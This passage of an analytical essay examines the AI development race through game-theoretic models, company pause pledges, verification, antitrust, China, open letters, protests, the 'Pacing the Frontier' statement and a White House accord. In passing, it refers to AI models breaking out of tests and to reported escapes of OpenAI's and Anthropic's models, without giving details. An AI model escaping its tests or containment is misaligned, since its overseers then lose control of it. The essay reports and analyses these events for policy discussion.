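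Some readers answered that these executives would lose their power if they stopped building AI, which is true of most of them. Another reader thought the executives would agree to a pause only once they were truly afraid. A simple game shows how much their fear would help bring about a pause.

### A game for two companies

Suppose two companies each choose whether to stop or race, and they value the outcomes much as the person in the earlier example did. If both stop, the outcome is worth 1 to each. If either races, the outcome is worth 0 to each if there is a catastrophe and 1.2 if AI goes well. When AI goes well, a company that raced gets an extra 0.03 if its rival also raced, or 0.1 if it raced alone. The risk of catastrophe is the same whether one company races or both do.

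| What happens | Value to the company at 20% risk | Value to the company at 30% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Both stop | 1 | 1 |
| Both race | 0.984 | 0.861 |
| It races and the rival stops | 1.04 | 0.91 |
| It stops and the rival races | 0.96 | 0.84 |

At a 20% risk this is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by racing, whatever the other does, though both would do better if both stopped. So both race and get 0.984 instead of 1.

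At a 30% risk, racing alone is worth only 0.91, so a company that trusts its rival to stop does better by stopping too. It still races if it expects the rival to race. This situation is called an assurance game. With these values, the companies face a prisoner's dilemma only when the risk is between about 19% and 23%. In that range, both would rather stop together than race together, but each does better by racing even if it trusts the other to stop. Below about 19%, both would rather race than stop together, so they would gain nothing from agreeing to stop.

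Persuasion can therefore change the companies' incentives without ending the race. Two companies that both put the risk at 30% will keep racing if each expects the other to. But a company that puts the risk at 25% should stop if it thinks there is at least a 47% chance that its rival will stop, and at 30% it needs only a 19% chance. Fear of the rival raises this threshold. If life under the rival's superintelligence would be no better than ordinary life, and only staying in the race can prevent that outcome, a company that puts the risk at 30% needs at least a 64% chance that its rival will stop.

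When its rival keeps racing, a company can benefit from stopping only if that slows the whole field. If stopping alone cuts the risk from 30% to 29%, it is worth 0.852 to the company, less than the 0.861 from racing too. With the same one-point reduction, a company would stop regardless of what its rival did only if it put the risk above 60%.

The two companies may also disagree about the risk. If one puts it at 30% and the other at 10%, the less worried company races whatever the other does. The more worried one knows this and races too, so persuading only one of them changes nothing.

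The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, thinks people are too quick to assume a prisoner's dilemma. In his example, a country faces a 50% chance of extinction if it builds superintelligence first and a 60% chance if its competitor does, so it should rush if the competitor is rushing. But if neither rushes, the risk is 10%. Rushing alone would therefore add 40 percentage points, and the country may well decide that winning isn't worth that. Carlsmith warns that pessimism can be self-fulfilling, because a country that is certain its rival will rush has good reason to rush too. He accepts that someone who doesn't believe in the danger will rush whatever others do, and wouldn't want an agreement.

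### What the race models add

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an influential model of an AI race in 2016, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on. In the model, each team chooses how much safety to keep, and more safety slows it down. The team with the highest score, its ability minus its safety, wins, and its chance of avoiding disaster equals its level of safety. Every team can improve its chance of winning by cutting safety, which pushes the others to cut theirs.

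Adding teams can raise the risk, partly because the leader is then likely to have a closer rival. Letting teams know each other's ability can also raise it. If every team has this information and the losers get nothing, the leader keeps only as much safety as it can without losing its lead. If its lead is 30% of the ground it would lose by being fully safe, it keeps 30% safety, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. Teams that don't know how they rank tend to keep more safety than those that do.

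Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argued in 2025 that a race to superintelligence defeats its own purpose. A country races because it believes the winner will have decisive power over everyone else. If that is true, a rival that expects to lose has a strong reason to attack before the race ends, and haste makes the winner more likely to lose control of its AI. The argument should persuade anyone who accepts that superintelligence would be both decisive and hard to control, but many officials accept only that it would be decisive.

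Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, modelled two countries that can either race, with a 15% chance of catastrophe if they win, or pause to maximise safety. What each should do depends mainly on how bad a catastrophe is compared with how good a safe victory is. For evenly matched countries in a race where the loser gets nothing, their formulas give these results:

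- Both race if a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as victory is good.
- Each pauses if it trusts the other to pause when the ratio is between 1.6 and 8.9.
- Each pauses whatever the other does if the ratio is higher still.

If winning brings less advantage over the loser, or if both sides are less sure that superintelligence is possible, these thresholds fall.

A large lead makes a joint pause harder. Roussel and colleagues modelled a race between two countries. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both paused. When a catastrophe is between about 1.4 and 3.6 times as bad as victory is good, the leader pauses and the laggard races, an outcome they call "Subversion". This raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12% to 38%. Companies could end up in the same position, so advocates who persuade only the leading company to pause may increase its rivals' chance of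 winning.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) is much more pessimistic. Tan assumes that the race is already under way and that the rival will deploy its AI. A catastrophe would then hurt the party that waits as much as the party that deploys, so its size cancels out of the comparison. The same thing happens in the two-company game. If the rival races, racing yields 1.23 and stopping yields 1.2, each multiplied by the same chance of survival, so greater fear alone never makes stopping the better option. Tan predicts that even serious accidents won't stop the race. Tan reports that Abraham, Kavner and Moon, who modelled the choice before a race begins, found that cooperation can be stable once the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first.

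Tan's result depends on the assumptions that second place is worth almost nothing and that one company's restraint doesn't change what its rival does. OpenAI paused its most advanced training for 11 days in the middle of the race, which doesn't fit the model well, though so short a pause sets a company back very little. If Tan is even partly right, advocates should spend less effort on describing the catastrophe and more on reducing what the winner gains. Tan proposes making companies liable for unsafe deployment and having the winner share its gains. If such sharing cut the reward for racing alone from 0.1 to 0.03 in the two-company game, racing alone at a 20% risk would be worth 0.984 instead of 1.04, and the prisoner's dilemma would become an assurance game.

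### Promises to stop if others stop

Several leaders have said roughly that they would hold back if their rivals did, as a player in an assurance game would. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did the same. Hassabis told an interviewer at Davos in January 2026 that he would probably support a pause if every other company and country joined it. Altman made a similar offer to OpenAI's staff in September.

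Anthropic stated an expectation, not a commitment, and attached demanding conditions to it. Well-funded developers in several countries would have to agree to stop on the same terms, and someone would have to decide what triggers the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Anthropic said that one company could pause immediately, but that this would mainly change which company was ahead. Quartz reported that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark compared the situation to driving a car with a gas pedal and no brake.

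These promises are little evidence of how a company would behave, because a company in a prisoner's dilemma would make the same promise and then break it. Observers can also find other motives for making them. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic reportedly filed for its stock market listing days before calling for a pause.

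Anthropic also wrote that "the incentive to defect quietly is enormous" in any joint pause, because whoever continued could take the lead. That incentive exists in a prisoner's dilemma but not in an assurance game, where a company that believes its rival has stopped would rather stop too. So either Anthropic's leaders think the benefit of leading is large relative to the risk, or they doubt that their rivals are as frightened as they are. Advocates would need to know which, because more evidence of danger would help in the first case, and persuading the rivals would help in the second.

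Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that OpenAI would withhold further scaling on its own if necessary, and that he expected and hoped for voluntary slowdowns "to become commonplace until shared safety bars are established". But he also wrote that OpenAI was directing its research towards recursive self-improvement because he saw no other way to remain at the frontier.

### What has spread so far

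In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes how he thinks restraint can spread without any agreement, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few candidates.

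One recent case supports Amodei. In September he committed Anthropic to letting independent evaluators work inside the company, and Altman soon said that OpenAI would do the same, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Later that month a White House accord encouraged similar steps across the industry. However, a company gives up little by admitting evaluators and may attract staff by doing so, whereas a company that stops building better models has much less to offer ambitious recruits. Amodei also says that his approach works best for the company in the lead, so a company that follows it has a reason not to fall behind.

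Restraint that requires a bigger sacrifice has spread less. Anthropic's training delay had been public since late October, but apparently neither OpenAI nor Google had announced a matching one by early December.

Google released Gemini 4 Neon on November 18, its fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Google must have trained the model earlier, and Anthropic did not announce its delay prominently until November 30, so the release isn't evidence that Google exploited the delay. Anthropic also released new models that month, which shows that a company can keep releasing products at full speed while it holds back training. Outsiders therefore can't use releases to tell which companies have slowed their training.

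### Whether a shutdown would shock the others

Some advocates want a frontier company to go much further and close, announcing that it is doing so because it doesn't know how to stop its product from killing everyone. Rivals often say someone else would build the technology anyway. These advocates reply that governments and competitors could hardly ignore such an announcement from a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. They think closing would do more good than racing ahead with some safety research on the side, even if it didn't solve the coordination problem.

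In the two-company game, a shutdown proves to the rival that its competitor has stopped. That is enough for the rival to stop too if it already puts the risk of catastrophe above 23%. The shutdown may also raise the rival's estimate. A rival at 20% would pass 23% if it thought a shutdown was 1.2 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in a safe one. A rival at 10% would have to think it 2.7 times as likely. Giving up a hugely valuable business could plausibly be evidence that strong. But if the rival has seen the same research, it mostly learns how its competitor interprets that research.

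The argument is considerably weaker in the real industry, which has more than two companies. If Anthropic closed, OpenAI and Google would still have each other to worry about. Each might be frightened enough to stop if the other did, but carry on because the other hasn't.

Nobody has tried this, so the evidence is indirect. Jacob Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares when he resigned, and within days several chief executives had endorsed a slower pace. One credible person's financial sacrifice changed what powerful people said. A company's closure would cost far more and attract more news coverage, but it too might change what people say more than what they build.

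Sceptics think outsiders would assume that a company that stopped developing AI was unprofitable and had invented a noble excuse. This explanation would be hard to believe of Anthropic, which investors valued at about $1.5 trillion at its listing, and easier to believe of a struggling competitor.

A bigger problem is that a closed company's researchers could join rivals, and its suppliers could put the chips it had reserved to other uses. Anthropic's suppliers include Google and a SpaceX subsidiary, which both belong to corporate groups with their own AI businesses. A company that stopped training but stayed open could keep many of those people and chips for safety research, and could threaten to resume training if its rivals didn't stop too. Some supporters of a shutdown accept this as an alternative. It would be a weaker signal than closing, because others would wonder how long it would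 last, but it would also help rivals less.

### Pachocki's common limit

On November 22, 2026, Pachocki proposed a limit that all developers could adopt, based on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). Lower perplexity means better prediction. Developers would promise not to go below an agreed perplexity until they had reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, and Altman backed the idea, according to Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*.

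OpenAI published its own figures to start the process. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 on OpenAI's main test and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further dramatic abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5's average uncertainty about the next token was equivalent to a choice among about 2.7 equally likely tokens, compared with about 2.1 for the model at 0.76.

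A number is much easier to check than a promise to be careful. But OpenAI measured its models on its own private code, and other developers use different tests and training data. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* notes that they also divide text into tokens differently. A model that reasons at length before answering can also become more capable without its perplexity falling, so a developer could respect the limit and still build something far more dangerous. Pachocki acknowledged most of these problems and wanted to combine perplexity with other measurements. The Vanguard USA found no other developer that had agreed.

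A common limit would also stop the leader first. If the limit were 0.70, a leader at 0.72 would soon reach it and have to wait while a rival at 0.80 caught up. More companies would be level when the limit was lifted, and in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model a smaller lead means less safety. The milestone would therefore have to improve safety enough to offset the closer race.

Their model also makes it unclear whether companies should publish the figures at all. Pachocki wrote that the figures help competitors see where OpenAI stands, but he accepted that drawback because shared safety measures are urgent. A perplexity score can be evidence that a rival has stopped, which makes it easier for a company to stop, or that a rival is just behind, which may make stopping harder.

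### Proof that a rival has stopped

Anthropic wrote that training runs use general-purpose equipment and are "far easier to conceal than missile silos". It cited a nuclear arms treaty as evidence that countries can build systems to check on each other, but acknowledged that such systems and the trust behind them took decades to develop.

The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* compares the problem with the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963. The treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which countries could detect from a distance, but allowed underground tests, which they couldn't. A data centre that is training its own successor looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions.

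Any restriction on training is hard to check from outside while companies keep serving customers, because their chips stay busy whether or not they are training models. Shutting down whole data centres would be easier to see, since they use enormous amounts of electricity, but hardly anyone in the industry is offering to do that. A slower pace is harder to verify than a stop, because even an inspector who sees everything has to judge how fast the company would otherwise have gone.

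Evaluators inside the companies could help because they would see the training runs directly, and Amodei calls them the key step for verifying any promise about pace. But they can vouch only for companies that let them in. For everyone else, chips are probably the best thing to watch. According to openparliament.ca, the AI researcher David Krueger told Canadian parliamentarians that the companies' chief executives are desperate for something to defuse the race but generally think that's impossible. He disagreed, because no one can keep up the current pace without huge numbers of chips and the energy to run them.

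Based on the numbers in the two-company game, checks that catch most cheating might be enough for companies that are already frightened of the risk from AI. They would be less useful for a company that dreads its rival winning or thinks the risk is small.

### Antitrust law

A formal agreement would give companies more confidence in one another than separate promises do, but American law may forbid it. The Sherman Act bars rivals from agreeing to restrict output, and Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that a joint slowdown could look like such an agreement. Existing legal protection for joint research covers slowdown agreements only partly.

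Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, reports that Amodei asked for a waiver that would let competing companies discuss joint limits on how fast they develop AI. According to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*, OpenAI's Chris Lehane said the companies didn't need a waiver to work together on safety. Both could be right, because companies might need a waiver to agree to build fewer or weaker models but not to share methods for testing them.

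Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google within about a week of Amodei's September essay, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow AI. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that they built the complaint from the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordinating on pace would need a waiver and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one. The plaintiffs allege harm to paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Whatever its merits, the suit gives company lawyers a reason to tell executives to say less about stopping together.

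Specialists disagree about whether antitrust law allows AI companies to agree to slow down. Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* quotes John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, a consumer group, who thinks the companies created their own legal problem by talking about slowing down. In his view, if they had talked about developing safety procedures together, slower releases would have been only a side effect. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that the law protects agreements to prevent a catastrophe because they increase output and help competition.

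Politics may matter more than either argument. The companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption, and the Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it a pretext for a cartel. Some lawmakers, regulators and smaller companies worried that a waiver would strengthen the largest developers, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. That worry is reasonable, because an agreement among the leaders that didn't restrain them could easily end up restraining only newcomers.

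American courts don't punish rivals for behaving alike unless they agreed to do so. A company may stop on its own and hope that others follow, and a legislature may order all of them to stop. A private agreement between companies carries the most legal risk, but it is what two frightened competitors would be most likely to seek.

### China and models anyone can download

Even a perfect agreement among American companies would leave out China. Axios reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruled out a pause because "the Chinese won't pause" and said that if China pulled ahead on AI, "nothing else matters". Trump likewise said that "whoever wins AI wins". The New Indian Express points out that such statements amount to assuming the maximum winner's advantage in Roussel and colleagues' model, which leaves the least room for agreement.

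Some statements by Chinese leaders and companies support Bessent. Roussel and colleagues note that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. Alberto reports that China dismissed Amodei's September proposal as a "Cold War playbook", and that the state-run newspaper Global Times called it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

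But besides asking China to slow down, Amodei wanted tighter controls on the chips and chipmaking equipment that China can buy, according to The Indian Express. A Chinese official could reject that package and still accept a pause that bound both countries equally. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a wider lead also makes the laggard less willing to pause. Chip controls may still be worth having, because they make a laggard that keeps racing less likely to win, but they probably make an agreement harder to reach.

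Other Chinese statements sound quite different. At Davos in January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang said that a driver wouldn't feel safe pressing the gas pedal without being sure that the brakes worked. Clark made a similar comparison a year and a half later. Since then, the White House has set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, as Amodei noted in November. A hotline is a much smaller step than a pause, but the United States has not offered China a joint pause, so nobody has tested whether China would refuse one.

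Models with downloadable weights make the problem worse, because no agreement can recall them. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run the model, modify it and remove its safeguards. Axios reported in July that such models, many of them Chinese, were closing the gap with the leaders and putting advanced abilities beyond any one company's or government's control. If these models are six months behind, a leading company that stops alone keeps its latest abilities from becoming widely available for about six months.

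That estimate assumes that the followers would continue at the same speed if the leaders stopped. They may not, because some learn from the leaders' published methods and some train their models on the leaders' outputs. A leader that stopped would cut off both sources, which would slow some of its rivals even if they weren't persuaded to slow down.

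## What open letters and protests aimed at the companies achieved

Since 2023, campaigners and company staff have made several public appeals to all the leading companies together, which avoids asking any one of them to stop alone. In general, more people inside the companies agreed with the appeals that required the companies to give up less.

| Appeal | Request | Leaders of frontier companies who agreed |
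|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Train nothing more powerful than GPT-4 for six months | Elon Musk, who was also founding xAI |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority | Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Prohibit superintelligence until it is safe and the public wants it | None |
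| Hunger strikes and marches, 2025 and 2026 | Mostly, promise to pause if every rival does | None |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | US government help in developing ways to slow AI | Amodei, and OpenAI as a company |

### The two appeals of 2023

The Future of Life Institute published the pause letter about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories wanted every laboratory to stop for at least six months, publicly and verifiably, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the field's best-known researchers. Yudkowsky did not sign, because he thought the signatories were asking for far too little.

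No leading company said it had paused in response to the letter. Altman complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. He also said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time. For part of the six months, then, OpenAI did roughly what the signatories wanted, apparently for its own reasons. Google announced in May that it was training Gemini, its competitor to GPT-4.

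That September, Max Tegmark, the physicist who heads the institute, told the Guardian that many executives had privately wanted a pause but were trapped in a race to the bottom, and that no company could pause alone. He still thought the letter had achieved more than he expected. He said it had made fear of AI respectable, and he pointed to hearings in the US Senate and an AI safety summit that Britain was about to host. But Tegmark was judging his own campaign, and ChatGPT would have attracted politicians' attention without a letter. His claim about respectability is easier to believe, because two months after the letter the heads of the leading companies signed a warning about extinction.

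The Center for AI Safety organised that warning, a single sentence that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei could sign it without promising to do anything, since it didn't mention stopping or slowing down. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted it in her annual speech to the European Parliament in September 2023, though the Commission had already proposed its AI Act two years before.

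The three leaders probably signed in May and not in March because the organisers asked for something different, since new evidence about AI can hardly explain the timing.

### The call to prohibit superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute went much further, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable, and strong public support. More than 100,000 people signed the statement, including Bengio, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. The signatories' political views ranged much more widely than in 2023, but no head of a frontier company signed, and no company changed its plans.

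A forum post, *AI company heads should sign the Superintelligence Statement (by their professed values)*, argues that Musk, Hassabis and Amodei should have been the easiest to persuade. It suggests that they are reluctant partly because people dislike calling for things they think unlikely, which helps keep those things unlikely. They may also feel awkward demanding collective action that they don't intend to take alone.

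The second reason is weak. A company in a prisoner's dilemma prefers a ban on everyone even while it races, so its chief executive could sign such a statement without hypocrisy. Executives who refuse may think a ban would be worse than the race, as Amodei's later description of a pause as "undesirable" suggests, or they may fear how investors and recruits would react if they signed. Advocates would learn more by asking executives why they refuse than by getting another refusal.

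### Hunger strikes and marches

In early September 2025 an activist named Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco, demanding that the company stop developing AI. A few days later Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher, began one outside Google DeepMind in London. His demand was narrower. He wanted Hassabis to say publicly that DeepMind would stop developing frontier models if all the other major companies agreed to do the same. Trazzi ended his strike after about a week because of his health, and Reichstadter ended his after about a month. Neither company met their demands.

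One critic told Trazzi that a hunger strike is a bad tool for anyone who doesn't want to make its target look like a villain, because the public will see a target who refuses as one. The critic also thought that the companies would almost certainly never all agree to stop unless the US government told them to, and that it would be better to ask Hassabis to call on the government to stop everyone.

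Four months later, Hassabis came close to granting the request when he told an interviewer at Davos that he would probably support a universal pause. He was giving an opinion and did not commit DeepMind to anything. Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026) reports that Trazzi's group cites the remark on its website. The strike may have helped get people asking the question, but nobody has shown that it changed his answer.

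Trazzi turned to marches in 2026. Nearly 200 people walked from Anthropic to OpenAI and xAI in March, and about 400 marched on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on July 11. The organisers demanded only that every major laboratory's chief executive publicly commit to pausing if every other major laboratory credibly did so. Between the two marches, Anthropic said it expected to slow down on roughly those terms. Trazzi explained in *Michael Trazzi's quick takes* that the July march was meant to turn such expectations into commitments. Financial Express found no direct response from the companies.

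It's odd that no company promised to stop if its rivals did too, since it would have had to do little until they made the same promise. Executives may not have wanted to reward a protest, and their lawyers may have worried that a public offer to stop together would look like collusion.

The July crowd was twice the size of the March one, partly because the organisers had allied with other groups. Trazzi quotes Scott Alexander's estimate that about half the participants would come from campaigns such as those against data centres. Marchers complained about rents, layoffs and pollution as well as extinction, which made the single demand less clear. Trazzi also led chants of expletives against Altman and Amodei, the two people he was asking for a promise. Byrnes had warned in 2022 that such hostility would make developers harder to persuade.

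### "Pacing the Frontier"

The July 2026 statement came from inside the companies, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. In about 150 words on the statement's website, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control it. They added that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow the whole frontier. They therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but didn't describe them or suggest when anyone should use them. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause".

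akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of the list from the day of publication, has 1,134 signatures, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The total passed 1,300 within a week, and the programmer Simon Willison recorded 1,324.

By the evening of July 28, an estimated 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed (546 of 5,567), compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's (350 of 10,473) and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's (199 of 10,219). Mowshowitz reproduces these figures from Andrew Trask, who took the staff totals from LinkedIn. The totals include salespeople and recruiters, so the share among researchers was probably higher. Google DeepMind's figure could be too high, because the list of signatories includes people from other parts of Google, such as its cloud business. Many employees had also had less than a day to decide. Still, the companies rank in the order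 one would expect if worried people choose to work at Anthropic.

The seniority of some signatories was more striking than their number. Amodei and several other Anthropic co-founders signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Mowshowitz noticed that SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI, was the only conspicuous absence.

Anthropic endorsed the statement, and OpenAI agreed that the world would at some point need to pace AI development. Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately reply, according to *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026). Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, Axios reported. So the statement was hardly a staff revolt, and it put no pressure on Anthropic or OpenAI to act. Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories, nearly a quarter, withheld their names.

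### How much a statement should say

Mowshowitz called this the most important open letter in years and said it made him noticeably more hopeful that humanity would survive. He credited the wording, in which the organisers separated preparing for a slowdown from starting one, replaced "pause" with "pacing", and avoided spelling out the worst dangers.

Nate Soares went through the statement clause by clause and found most of it too soft. It opens by saying that AI could create a dramatically better future but that this "is not guaranteed". Soares pointed out that experts disagree about whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is 2 to 20% or above 90%, and that engineers who described a bridge with such odds that way would look negligent. He thought "emerging risks" was ambiguous, because a reader might think of models that break out of tests while a signatory might mean future machines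 that displace humanity. He would have written that society may need "the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". He was still glad that the statement existed and grateful to its organisers.

Mowshowitz preferred Soares's sentence too, but thought many people would not have signed a statement that included the word "stop". The two disagree less about the danger than about whether a joint statement should show officials that the concern is widespread in the industry, which takes a long list of names, or tell them more bluntly what the concern is.

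The softer wording hides how far the signatories disagree. Vie McCoy of OpenAI signed and wrote, "I'm not in favor of stopping." Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. An official who sees 1,300 names can't tell how many agree with Carroll, and only 76 of the first 1,171 signatories had added a comment. The organisers of a future statement could list several requests and ask each person to mark the strongest one they would support. That would keep the list of names long and show how many people support stronger requests.

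Signatories made very different choices afterwards. Jacob Coxon signed and resigned from Anthropic six weeks later, while Evan Hubinger also signed but stayed at the company.

### Whether insiders made it easier for governments to act

A statement that changes nothing inside a company could still reduce risk if it helps a government act. Two of Mowshowitz's readers disagreed about how likely that was. One thought staff letters work when they put pressure on managers, as at OpenAI in November 2023, and compared this letter to the opposition to nuclear weapons from physicists who had little influence on policy even though they had built the weapons. The other, who sometimes speaks to policymakers, said such letters were extremely useful because policymakers know they can't judge the technology themselves, and a credible public signal makes it easier for them to justify doing more.

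Some evidence supports the second view. On August 4, Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, cited the signatories when he called for "clear, mandatory rules of the road" in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026). But he also cited the escapes of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, which might have been enough on their own to prompt his call.

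The sponsors of state AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California instead asked the laboratories to negotiate a pacing agreement immediately, with outsiders to verify it (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, 2026). They said AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act. They still wanted laws, but by early September some of the legislators most willing to regulate were waiting for the companies to act, while company staff were waiting for a government to create a way to slow development.

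The White House had intervened before any of this, and more forcefully, in response to the models' capabilities rather than a petition. In June President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for examining frontier models before release, apparently because of their hacking abilities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Nolan reports that Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6.

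Company leaders had asked for oversight before their staff did. Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI government oversight* reports that in mid-July Hassabis proposed an American standards body that would receive new models 30 days before launch and could lead to a coordinated slowdown if it found major risks. Altman, Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised the plan. Jack Clark of Anthropic said everyone at the frontier now agreed that third parties should test AI systems, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). This makes it hard to separate the statement's effect from that of the leaders' own lobbying.

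### The White House accord

The clearest result of that summer's appeals was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Musk's xAI signed on September 29, 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company monitors its models during training and use, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An outside auditor assesses both, and an independent committee of the board oversees all three.

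The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirement, though it allows that a law might eventually make sense. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no government-appointed auditor or common testing method, so a company can choose its own auditor and, to some extent, how it is tested.

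On December 3 administration officials and the companies set dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By December 31 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting controls in place. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards, and "will aim" to have held a board committee meeting on its compliance. Outsiders will be able to check whether a company has hired an auditor, but will find it much harder to tell whether the auditor can see enough to be useful.

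The July signatories had asked for an international effort to develop ways of slowing down, but none of the four layers involves another country or limits how fast a company may build. The signatories got a version of the one thing that, according to Clark, the companies already agreed on. Outside auditors could eventually help verify a slowdown, but the accord sets no limit for them to verify. The law firm Crowell & Moring thought the White House had gone in the opposite direction from the mounting calls for regulation.

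### What the companies lobbied for

Alex Bores says technology companies lobby against the rules they request, and the easiest place to test that charge is his own bill. New York's RAISE Act requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and to report serious incidents within 72 hours. Bores and his co-sponsor originally wanted fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount* reports that the final law reduced them to $1 million and $3 million, to match California's more closely. A $1 million fine would cost Anthropic about as much as ten minutes of the computing it has agreed to buy. Reporting incidents probably matters more to a company of that size than the fine.

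When Bores ran for Congress in 2026, the political group Leading the Future spent $7.6 million against him. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. The group says it supports regulation but wants Congress to take the lead, according to AP's *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (2026). That position is less convincing because federal bills had stalled, as WUWM's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) reported in June.

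Groups that Anthropic partly funded spent more than $10 million supporting Bores, but he still lost. The race attracted more than $40 million of outside money, according to Gioino (2026), in *'Give the American people a say in how AI develops'*. Since more AI money supported him than opposed him, his defeat doesn't show that the industry can remove any legislator it dislikes. WUWM thought the advertising had mainly made him better known. But other legislators will have noticed that Leading the Future announced its plan to target him before the governor had signed the bill.

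So the charge fits OpenAI and its backers better than it fits Anthropic. Three weeks after Bores criticised OpenAI's efforts against mandatory audits, Brockman signed an accord promising voluntary outside audits. OpenAI has since supported some state laws, partly at its staff's urging, but Altman's support for regulation still varies. He endorsed Amodei's call for a slower pace. Less than a month later, in October, he told Politico that he favoured a "lighter touch regulatory stance" and that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits, according to the L.A. Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026).

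The columnist who reported the Politico interview thinks AI companies want only the regulation they have designed themselves. Critics on both the left and the right also suspect that the calls to slow down are self-interested. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, suggest that the real reason for the calls could be how fast Anthropic and OpenAI spend their investors' money. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that David Sacks dared the two companies to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, Sacks wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", which means an industry bending the rules to its own advantage.

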